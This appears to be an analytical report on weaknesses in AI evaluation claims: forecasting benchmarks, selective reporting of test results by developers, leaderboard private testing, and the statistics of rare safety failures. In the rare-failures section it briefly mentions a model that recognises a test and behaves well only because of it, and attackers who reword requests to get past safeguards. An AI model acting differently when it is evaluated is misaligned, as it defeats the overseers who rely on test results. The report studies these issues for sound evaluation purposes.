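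To support the claim, the team backtested the bot on questions that had resolved after what they believed was GPT-4o's training cutoff. They relied on the search engine's date setting to hide later articles. On 177 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, the bot was right 87.7 percent of the time and the crowd 87.0 percent, a difference of about one event. This measure ignores how confident each forecast was.

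*Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2024) reports that a thread about the result had more than half a million views within two days. Critics responded almost as quickly. A LessWrong commenter doubted that search engines could filter out recent events, citing a search about an Israeli attack on Iran. Danny Halawi, who had built an earlier forecasting system, objected that GPT-4o knew about events after the assumed cutoff. He then ran the team's code on 324 questions that had opened after November 2023. The bot's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.195, and the crowd's was 0.141. A gap that large over 324 questions is hard to attribute to chance.

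To reduce leaks through search, the team used a second filter to discard articles that obviously contained later information. Paleka and colleagues credit the team for this but note that the filter will miss some of these articles. A filter on search results also could not remove anything that GPT-4o had already learned in training.

The original result may have been right for those 177 events, but it did not hold up on newer ones. In the first round of ForecastBench, a live test from that summer that had no leakage problem, GPT-4o did worse than superforecasters, scoring 0.133 against their 0.096. The model had different instructions in this test, but it had access to news and market prices.

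### How ForecastBench works

Every two weeks, ForecastBench's software draws 500 unresolved questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One example is whether a human will step onto Mars by 2030. The software generates the other half from public data, using templates. One of these might be whether the Philippines will have more riots in a given 30-day period than its average over the past year.

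*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes software that fixes the questions ten days before forecasts are due. AI teams receive the questions only 24 hours before the deadline, which leaves little time for people to make the forecasts by hand. The software then scores each forecast as the events resolve. A new model appears on the main leaderboard only after 50 days, because earlier scores are too unreliable.

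The human comparison group is 39 superforecasters who took part once, in July 2024. Over nine days, each forecast 20 questions from a set of 200 alone, then saw and discussed the others' forecasts. On average, eight people answered each question, and ForecastBench uses their median forecast. Separately, 500 members of the public took a one-hour survey. In the first results, the superforecasters scored 0.096, the public 0.121 and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.122.

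Today's models answer different questions from those the superforecasters answered in 2024, so the organisers adjust the scores for difficulty. For a market question, the adjusted score is the forecaster's Brier score minus the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market price scored 0.100, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.017. Template questions have no market price, so the organisers use a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of every question and the skill of every forecaster together, from the questions that more than one forecaster answered.

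This method can compare two forecasters who never answered the same question by linking them through others who overlapped with both, but every link adds uncertainty. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledge in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5, the best model on their leaderboard in October 2025, answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters.

They also found that GPT-4.5 relied heavily on market prices. On the main leaderboard, the instructions to the model include the market price from ten days earlier. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price. A good score on market questions may therefore reveal little about a model's own judgement, although using the price is not cheating and the superforecasters could see it too.

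*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of ForecastBench's data, calculates how much seeing the market price improves a forecaster's score. On the leaderboard's present scale, a perfect score is 100, and always answering "50 percent" scores 50. ForecastBench's own simple test models scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it. A forecaster who submitted the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

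### The standings in 2026

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters. The best entry came from Cassi AI, a start-up whose system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. The institute tested whether Cassi's overall score differed from the superforecasters' and got a p-value of 0.41. By convention, only a value below 0.05 counts as evidence of a difference. The same test gave 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries and 0.14 for a Google DeepMind entry.

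These figures do not show that the models and the superforecasters are equally good, because a test with little data will usually miss a real difference. The institute wrote that the results fit parity better than an AI lead, and warned that the comparison with 2024 grows less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Two companies with a commercial interest in forecasting described the same leaderboard differently. *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a post by the forecasting start-up Lightning Rod, reported that the superforecasters' median still ranked first, at 69.3, with several models close behind, so "range" is a fair word. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, correctly objected that the leaderboard compared improving AI systems with a human score that had not changed since 2024.

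Cassi was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, with 76.6 points to their 75.6 on 11 August. Dominus gives the adjusted scores behind these figures, with 95 percent intervals. Cassi beat the market by 0.022 (0.006 to 0.040) and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017 (0.002 to 0.035), so Cassi's lead is about 0.005. If the two errors are independent, the true difference could be anything from 0.02 in the superforecasters' favour to 0.03 in Cassi's. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did worse than the market, and none was clearly better after a correction for the number of tests.

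Readers also need to check the date of any ForecastBench score. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August, the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, though their forecasts had not changed. The score fell because the leaderboard adds the average difficulty of all market questions back into each adjusted score, and the newer questions were harder.

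### How many questions it takes

Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions and their true average Brier scores differ by 0.01. How many questions must resolve before anyone can tell which forecaster is better?

The answer depends on how much the difference between their scores varies from one question to the next. Dominus' interval for the superforecasters against the market implies a standard deviation of about 0.065. If two other forecasters differ by a similar amount, and the questions are independent, the number needed is

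n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.065 ÷ 0.01)² ≈ 330.

The 1.96 sets the usual 95 percent threshold, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of clearing it.

The number of questions needed grows with the square of the precision required. Establishing a gap of 0.005 would take about 1,300 questions. The superforecasters have only 57 on the market side, so the gap there would have to be about 0.024. The number also depends heavily on the spread. If two forecasters disagreed more often, with a standard deviation of 0.13, establishing even a gap of 0.01 would take about 1,300 questions.

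Real questions are not independent, so a test needs even more of them. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that in September 2024 treats the result of the US presidential election as certain. Depending on who wins, it will do well or badly on dozens of questions about 2025. If questions come in groups of ten and score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the number of questions needed to detect a gap of 0.01 rises from 330 to about 630.

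A large number of forecasts can therefore be misleading. In ForecastBench's first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led GPT-4 Turbo by 0.003 across 6,389 forecasts, but Karger and colleagues could not rule out chance (p = 0.096). Many of those forecasts were about the same question at four different dates, or about combinations of two questions already in the set.

### Bots against professionals on the same questions

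Metaculus runs a contest that avoids the frozen comparison group. In early 2026, ten professional forecasters and a field of bots answered 99 of the same questions, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. The professionals had three days for each question, and the bots answered in the last hour and a half. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so the bots could not copy them.

Metaculus then compared the ten professionals, as a team, with a team of the ten best bots. This addresses a reader's objection, in a comment on *How well can large language models predict the future?*, that ForecastBench compares single models with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member. Metaculus also chose the bot team by its results on other questions, so a bot could not get onto the team through lucky answers to the shared ones.

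The score for each yes-or-no question is 100 times the difference between the two teams' logarithmic scores. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. Wilson (2026) published the latest figure in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* on 1 December.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
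| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.6 to 6.1, calculated from the p-value of 0.935 |

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did. By summer 2026, the difference was about 0.3 percent. This comparison is the best evidence that AI has caught up, because both groups answered the same questions at nearly the same time.

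Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. The choice of bots for the team also mattered a great deal, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

### What the start-ups and their supporters claimed

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) claimed in November that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional forecasting questions. Metaculus' summer result, published twelve days later, supports the claim that a team of selected bots can equal top human forecasters, but not that it can beat them.

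The claim that language models beat human forecasters rests partly on the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in August, including first, and that the start-up Preseen had come third in the spring. De Neufville works with Preseen, but the standings are public. They show that some bots now do better than nearly all the people who enter, but they are weaker evidence about which bot is best or whether the leader would win again.

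Metaculus concluded that none of the top ten bots in the spring contest clearly stood out. Hobbyists entered seven of the ten. The two entries from Preseen, a start-up, both averaged about 18.3 points per question, with intervals of 13.5 to 23.0 and 11.9 to 24.6. Mantic, another start-up, averaged 16.0 (11.7 to 20.3). Cassi, the leading AI on ForecastBench in July, came sixth with 14.2 (10.3 to 18.1).

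Some founders also claim to make money from their forecasts. In July, Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* described one who reported beating the stock market by 25 percent and prediction markets by similar margins. Alexander acknowledged that this could be luck but believed the claim. Profit is a demanding test because a trader has to know something that the price does not already reflect. Paleka and colleagues recommend live trading as the final check on a forecasting system, with detailed results by topic and time horizon. A founder's own account of trading profits is much weaker evidence, particularly since founders whose bots lost money have less reason to report their results.

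## Selective reporting of test results

Selective reporting means publishing some test results and leaving out others in a way that flatters the model. AI developers can mislead people this way even if an outsider checks every published figure and finds them all correct. They may do so without intending to deceive anyone. A team that tries several versions of a model and announces the highest score may think it is simply picking the best version.

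### The choices open to a developer

If the developers of two equally good models compare them on 20 benchmarks, each model will lead on about ten by luck alone. Each developer can then publish a chart showing only the benchmarks on which its own model leads.

The choice of benchmark matters more when models are better at some tasks than others, as real models are. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra scored 166 on this index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version but trailed Fable by 164 to 167 on the software engineering version. OpenAI could truthfully advertise the mathematics result, and Anthropic the software engineering result.

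A developer also decides how many attempts the model gets at each question. A model that solves a problem 20 percent of the time will solve it at least once in four attempts 59 percent of the time. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0 percent of problems on the SRE-Bench benchmark in one attempt and 99.2 percent within four. The four-attempt figure is useful to someone who can recognise a correct answer, but someone who will run the model only once needs the one-attempt figure.

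Leaving out test cases can have a smaller but noticeable effect on scores. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, has 500 tasks, but for a long time OpenAI scored its models on only 477 because the other 23 did not run properly on its systems. In April 2025 it announced a score of 54.6 percent for GPT-4.1 and added that the score would be 52.1 percent if the missing tasks were counted as failures. Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models. These omissions were public, but few people comparing the scores would have known about them.

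The choice of which rivals to include and how to test them can also make a model look better than it is. MindStudio, a software vendor, points out that OpenAI's launch chart compared Astra's 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with scores that older models got under less favourable conditions.

Tests that a developer never mentions are the hardest to study. Anka Reuel, Avijit Ghosh and colleagues tried to do so systematically in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), examining 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 183 later evaluations. The developers' reporting on social impacts was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Developers said in interviews that such disclosures were often a low priority unless they helped sell the product or satisfied a regulator. The study shows which subjects developers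 leave out, but it can't establish whether they skipped the tests or withheld results they disliked, and only withholding results is selective reporting.

### The arithmetic of picking the best

Suppose a developer has N variants of a model, all equally good, and tests each of them once. Each score equals the true level plus an error due to chance. The standard error is the typical size of that error. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of the N scores will exceed the true level, on average, by

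E(N) = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

standard errors. Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that a single error falls below x. Any of the N variants could come top with an error of x, and the errors of the other N − 1 must then all be lower.

The last column of the table applies this to a 500-question benchmark on which every variant would average 70 percent in the long run, which gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

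| Variants tested | Average excess of the top score, in standard errors | Average top score when the true level is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 71.2% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 71.7% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 73.2% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 74.1% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 74.6% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 75.1% |

A developer that tests 27 variants and reports only the best score can expect that score to be about two standard errors too high. About half the time, at least one of the 27 will score far enough above its true level for the difference to count as statistically significant at the usual 95 percent level. The inflation grows slowly after the first few variants, so a developer that tests only ten gets about three quarters of it.

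This calculation assumes that the variants' errors are independent and that the variants are equally good. Variants of one model often get the same questions wrong, so their errors are correlated. If the correlation is 0.75, the gain from picking the best is half as large. Variants also usually differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. If their true scores have a standard deviation of τ and the standard error is σ, the share of the lead that should remain on a fresh test is τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²). When τ equals σ, half of the lead is luck.

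### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model, and model A's chance of beating model B is

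1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400)).

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning 64 percent of votes, and a lead of 10 points means winning 51 percent.

Singh, Nan and colleagues studied records of about two million of these contests for *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). The records covered 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 contests from the site to look for models that developers were testing privately. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google, but none from a university. Including the site's separate leaderboard for images raised Meta's total to 43. The site did not require developers to publish the scores of these variants, so a developer could test many and publish only the best score.

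The researchers could not see the private scores, so they ran an experiment. They entered two identical copies of one of their own models, Aya-Vision-8B, under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

How much a developer gains from private testing is less clear. The paper reports in one place that testing 10 variants raised the best score in a simulation by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 variants raised it by about 50. By the formula above, the first result requires scores with a spread of about 65 points and the second requires a spread of about 27, so the estimated gain depends mostly on what the researchers assumed about the variants.

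LMArena made this objection in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, and it put the true gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also pointed out that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error.

LMArena's estimate looks about right for the effect of luck alone. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a rating has a standard error of roughly 6 points, so the highest-scoring of 50 equally good variants would gain about 14 points by chance, and the highest of 27 about 13. The gain is larger with fewer votes. The experiment's margins of about 21 points imply a standard error of about 11, so the highest of 27 would gain about 22 points. A developer that picks the higher of two scores from equally good variants benefits from this noise, so overlapping margins don't refute the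 researchers' complaint.

Gains of 50 or 100 points would require real differences in how much voters like the variants. LMArena considers finding the best variant a proper use of the site, which is reasonable if the developer then releases that variant. But a variant can win more Arena votes without being a better model. Singh and colleagues found that training a model on Arena data raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence about the live site. Private testing also gives developers more Arena data, since each variant collects prompts from visitors.

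The two sides also disagree about whether private testing is fair. Singh and colleagues describe it as an unstated privilege of a few large companies. LMArena says that it published its policy in March 2024, that any provider can test as many variants as the site has capacity for, and that it had tested nine for Cohere in 2025. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The paper discloses this conflict of interest.

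LMArena also argued that new votes soon cancel out any gain from luck. If the site pools 2,000 votes from private testing with 2,000 new ones, the expected gain falls by half. The operators promised to mark a score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrive, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. A developer that tests only ten would avoid the label and still gain about 12 points from luck on its first 2,000 votes.

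### Llama 4

Meta ran its private tests just before releasing the Llama 4 models in April 2025. It announced that one of these models, Maverick, had scored 1417 on Chatbot Arena, placing it second. Meta stated in the small print that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", which was different from the version people could download.

LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters. The public version came 32nd when the site tested it. Most of that drop must reflect real differences between the two versions, because in the experiment with identical copies, a chance difference of 17 points moved a model by only about five places. Anyone who reran Meta's test on the experimental version would probably have got a score close to 1417, but nobody could use that version in a product.

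### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of difficult math problems whose answers a computer can check. In December 2024, when no other model had solved more than 2 percent of them, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved over 25 percent. It said it had let the model use a great deal of computing power. Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10 percent.

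Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold, more computing power or different questions. OpenAI's result came from an earlier set of 180 problems, and Epoch's from a newer set of 290. The public o3 was also a different model from the one OpenAI had tested in December.

Chance can't plausibly explain the gap, which is about four times its standard error. The change of questions can't easily explain all of it either. Twenty-five percent of 180 problems is 45. If the newer set kept all the old problems, solving those 45 would give o3 a score between 15 and 16 percent, even if it failed every new one. In that case, the computing power, the scaffold or the model itself must account for some of the difference.

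OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark, which Epoch disclosed only when OpenAI announced the o3 result. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and it later arranged to withhold the solutions to about 50 problems from the company. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. But a developer can benefit from seeing a test even if it doesn't train on it, for example by using the questions to choose between training methods.

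Developers made fewer of these choices in later comparisons on FrontierMath. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Epoch ran every model on the same scaffold at maximum reasoning effort. Fable 5 solved 87 percent of the problems in the three easier tiers and 88 percent in the hardest.

### Two models that tie on benchmarks

Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how Epoch compared six models in November on tasks from its own staff's work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were nearly tied at the top of Epoch's benchmark index, but Astra averaged 65 percent on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable.

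*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether AI models can do Epoch's work, including designing graphics and planning research projects. Staff grade each result against the requirements a human employee would have to meet. A score of 100 percent means that Epoch would be content to hand the task over to a model. A score of 65 percent is a failure, because Epoch would reject or revise the work. None of the six models tested in November met the standard.

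These results do not show that the work test is right and the index wrong. A month earlier, the previous versions of the two models had tied at 65 percent on the work test. That round covered only five kinds of task at one small organisation, so a large gap could come from a few tasks that happened to suit one model. Still, benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, so a buyer who saw only benchmark scores could not learn that the models did worst on open-ended work that needed judgement.

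Independent testers also make choices that affect scores. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably. Removing it makes the test more useful for tracking what models still can't do, but lowers the average score of any model that would have passed the task. Epoch disclosed the change, so readers can allow for it.

### Software flaws found, reported and fixed

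Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models to look for security flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and reports the flaws it finds to the people who maintain it. It publishes running totals on a public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
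| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Some findings went to maintainers without outside review, so each row is not simply a subset of the one above.

A week later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gave a much lower number of fixes, 217, taken from a separate public ledger where Anthropic lists the status of individual findings. VulnCheck counted another 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported but not marked as fixed in the ledger, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

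KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, compared the two sources and found that both numbers were genuine. The dashboard counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered Anthropic's report. VulnCheck counted only ledger entries marked "fixed".

The fix rate therefore depends on which counts are used. Dividing 217 by all 37,966 possible flaws gives 0.6 percent, while dividing 629 by the 5,087 reported flaws gives 12 percent. The 12 percent figure is the fairer measure of what maintainers have done, because they can't fix flaws they haven't been told about. The 0.6 percent figure comes closer to measuring how few of the headline findings have led to better security.

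VulnCheck also stressed that Anthropic had recorded only 15 more fixes since September. But VulnCheck's previous analysis, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), reported that the dashboard showed 421 fixes then. By that measure, there were 208 more. Critics such as VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, can also report selectively.

Anthropic's most flattering figure, that 94.2 percent of the findings were real, covers only those that the outside firms reviewed, about 17 percent of the total. The firms did not review a random sample, since Anthropic gives priority to flaws that seem serious. The figure also includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. VulnCheck reports a very different result for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 reports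 from Anthropic's newer scanning service, confirmed six as minor flaws and not yet assessed the other nine. That service can send maintainers findings that no outside firm has reviewed, so the curl result does not contradict the 94.2 percent. But it does show why nobody should apply that rate to the 31,590 findings that the firms had not reviewed.

Anthropic publishes these definitions and says the number of fixes is a more reliable sign of impact than the number of confirmed flaws. VulnCheck and KIberblick could have this argument only because Anthropic had published every stage of the count.

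### Registering tests in advance

Medical researchers faced a similar problem and began to register their trials before running them. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large heart-disease trials funded by one US government institute. Before 2000, when registration became standard, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Other things also changed, so registration may not explain the whole difference, but it stopped researchers from choosing their main measure after seeing the data.

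An AI developer could register a test plan that lists the model version, test cases, number of attempts, measure and rival models, and promise to publish the result. If the plan had to stay secret, the developer could publish a hash of it, a short code that a computer calculates from a document. Changing one letter of the document produces a different code, and nobody can work out the text from the code. When the developer later releases the plan, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the plan has not changed.

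Anthropic already uses this method for software flaws. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a ledger containing a hash of each finding's details. Once the company publishes the details, outsiders can check them against the hash. Anthropic never removes a hash, even if it withdraws the finding. Without such a rule, a developer could register many predictions and delete the ones that failed.

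The ledger also has a weakness that a registry of tests would need to avoid. The commitment date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company calculated or published the hash, so an outsider can be sure only of the date the hash became public.

A larger problem with registration is that a developer can run a test privately, see a good result, and then register the same test as if it were new. Requiring an outsider to run the registered test would not help much, because the developer would already know roughly what result to expect. The test needs questions that the developer has not seen. Registering every test would also be impractical, since developers evaluate models constantly during training. Registering only the final tests that support claims in a system card would be more sensible.

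### Publishing every run

Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish the score of every variant, and suggest limiting each provider to three private variants at a time. That limit would reduce the expected gain from luck in one round of testing from 2 standard errors to 0.85. LMArena did not accept either proposal. Its policy is to publish scores only for publicly available models.

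Developers have a fair reason to dislike full publication, because it would show rivals what they were working on. They could still give readers most of the benefit by publishing the number of variants they tested, the average score and the margin of error. For example, a reader told that a score of 74 percent was the best of 27, with a standard error of 2 points, would know that luck might account for about 4 points of the score.

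A leaderboard can count only the tests run on its own site. If it publishes every run, developers may instead test several versions privately and submit only the one that scores best. This is less of a problem when the leaderboard uses new questions or new voters, because any luck in the private tests does not carry over.

### Questions held back from developers

Keeping the test questions secret prevents leakage but not selective reporting. A developer that submits 27 variants to a secret test and sees all the scores can still announce only the best one. To correct for this, the benchmark's owner has to retest the chosen variant on questions that played no part in the choice. If all the variants are equally good, the chosen one gains nothing from luck on average in the second test, however many the developer tried.

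A small set of withheld questions can detect only large differences. Suppose a model's true score is 25 percent, and Epoch compares its results on 50 withheld FrontierMath problems with its results on 240 that the developer has seen. The gap would have to reach about 13 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95 percent level. Writing hundreds of new problems for every release would be expensive, especially if each one takes experts days. Forecasting contests avoid this expense because new events provide questions for free.

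### Common reporting standards

STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published it in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, non-profit groups and AI companies. Developers who follow it explain how each test relates to a real threat, how they built and graded it, how hard they tried to bring out the model's full ability, how the model and any human comparison group performed, and how they interpreted the results.

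A standard like this would fix many of the problems with individual figures. A version for cybersecurity could have required OpenAI to state how many trials its zero percent for GPT-6 Astra was based on. Standard settings would also have made the difference in computing power much harder to miss when comparing o3's 25 percent with other models' scores. Complying would take developers little effort, since they already have the information.

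But a reporting standard covers only the tests that a developer chooses to describe. A developer could document nine tests perfectly and leave out a tenth that went badly, and a reader of the system card would see nothing wrong. To find the tenth test, a reviewer would need the developer's internal records of every evaluation it ran.

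## Safety records and rare failures

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked a planted target in 0 percent of cases, but did not give the number of trials. Readers need that number to calculate how low a failure rate the result can support.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, statisticians usually look for the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

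(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After n trials with no failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Doctors call this the rule of three and use it for complications they have not yet seen. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic warning against concluding too much from a count of zero.

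Zero failures in 50 runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 6 percent, and zero in 5,000 with a rate as high as about 0.06 percent. OpenAI's other figures imply at least about 400 runs, which would put Astra's failure rate on that test below about 0.75 percent.

A reported failure rate of zero may not be exact. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that "0%" with no denominator or rounding rule does not establish that there were no failures. One failure in 400 runs is 0.25 percent, which a developer who drops the decimals would report as 0. The paper also warns against treating every attempt as a separate trial. Some developers give a model up to 30 attempts at each task. Ten unsolved tasks then make 300 attempts, but if the model lacks a skill that a task requires, the 30th attempt at it provides almost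 no information beyond the first.

A test that finds no failures may be almost no evidence that a model is free of very rare ones. A model that causes harm once in 100,000 requests will pass a test of 1,000 requests 99 percent of the time, and a perfectly safe model will always pass, so a pass barely helps to tell them apart. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves more generally that for any limit on the number of trials, there is a failure rate below which a clean result is not informative evidence of safety. A clean result is even weaker evidence if the model recognises the test and behaves well for that reason, because all the trials then measure the same decision.

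### Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies is a Dallas company whose software drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. According to Healthcare Dive, it advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 percent and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which is the same figure.

By the rule of three, supporting that number would take 300,000 checked summaries with no severe errors. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, which was enough for such a check. But if a clinician needed five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, checking 300,000 would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work.

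Even 300,000 summaries would be enough only if Pieces found no severe errors in them. If the true rate were exactly one in 100,000, it would expect to find three and would have only a 5 percent chance of finding none. Each error it found would increase the number of summaries it had to check.

| Severe errors found | Upper limit on the rate after n checks | Checks needed to support "1 in 100,000" |
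|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,051,000 |

The checkers also have to notice the errors. If they catch only half, all the figures in the last column double.

In 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, called the advertised rates "likely inaccurate" and reached a settlement with Pieces that he described as the first of its kind. Pieces paid no money and denied wrongdoing, telling HIPAA Journal that it "believes strongly that it has accurately set forth its hallucination rate". The agreement runs for five years, though the state can end it sooner. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that Pieces must either disclose clearly what its metrics mean or have a third party substantiate them. Defining "severe" would help a hospital understand the claim, but supporting the claim would require a count of checked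 summaries.

### Attackers who can retry

An average failure rate describes a single request picked at random. Someone trying to get instructions for a weapon can keep asking. If a safeguard fails 2 percent of the time, independently, the chance that it fails at least once in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.98^100 = 87 percent.

The risk of at least one failure grows with the number of attempts, just as a model's benchmark score rises when it gets several attempts at each problem. To keep that risk down to 5 percent over 100 attempts, the failure rate would have to be about 1 in 2,000 per attempt, and a developer would need nearly 6,000 attempts without a failure to support a claim that the rate is that low.

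Real attempts are not independent, and readers cannot work out from the average failure rate how much that matters. Two safeguards can have the same 2 percent average if one fails 2 percent of the time on every request and the other always fails on 2 percent of requests and never on the rest. An attacker who repeats one request 100 times has an 87 percent chance of getting past the first safeguard at least once, but only a 2 percent chance of getting past the second. An attacker who rewords the request can get past the second one too, and then has a wording that works every time and can be shared.

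Developers can also limit the number of attempts. If a company closes an account after ten blocked requests, an attacker facing the first safeguard has about an 18 percent chance of success per account. A useful safety claim would therefore include the attacker's chance of success within a stated number of attempts, and whether the attacker could change the wording.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have the most developed safety record of any AI system used in public. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research organisation, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve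 and a half years to drive that far.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US metropolitan areas, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Reaching 275 million miles will not settle the question. That figure assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million. Waymo does not report deaths separately because, it says, it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. The national death rate also covers freeways and country roads, while Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets in its cities.

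More common outcomes give a much clearer answer. The table shows crashes per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The first row is based on very few crashes. Waymo's figures imply three, where human drivers would have had about 58. If we treat the human rate as exact, three crashes are consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent.

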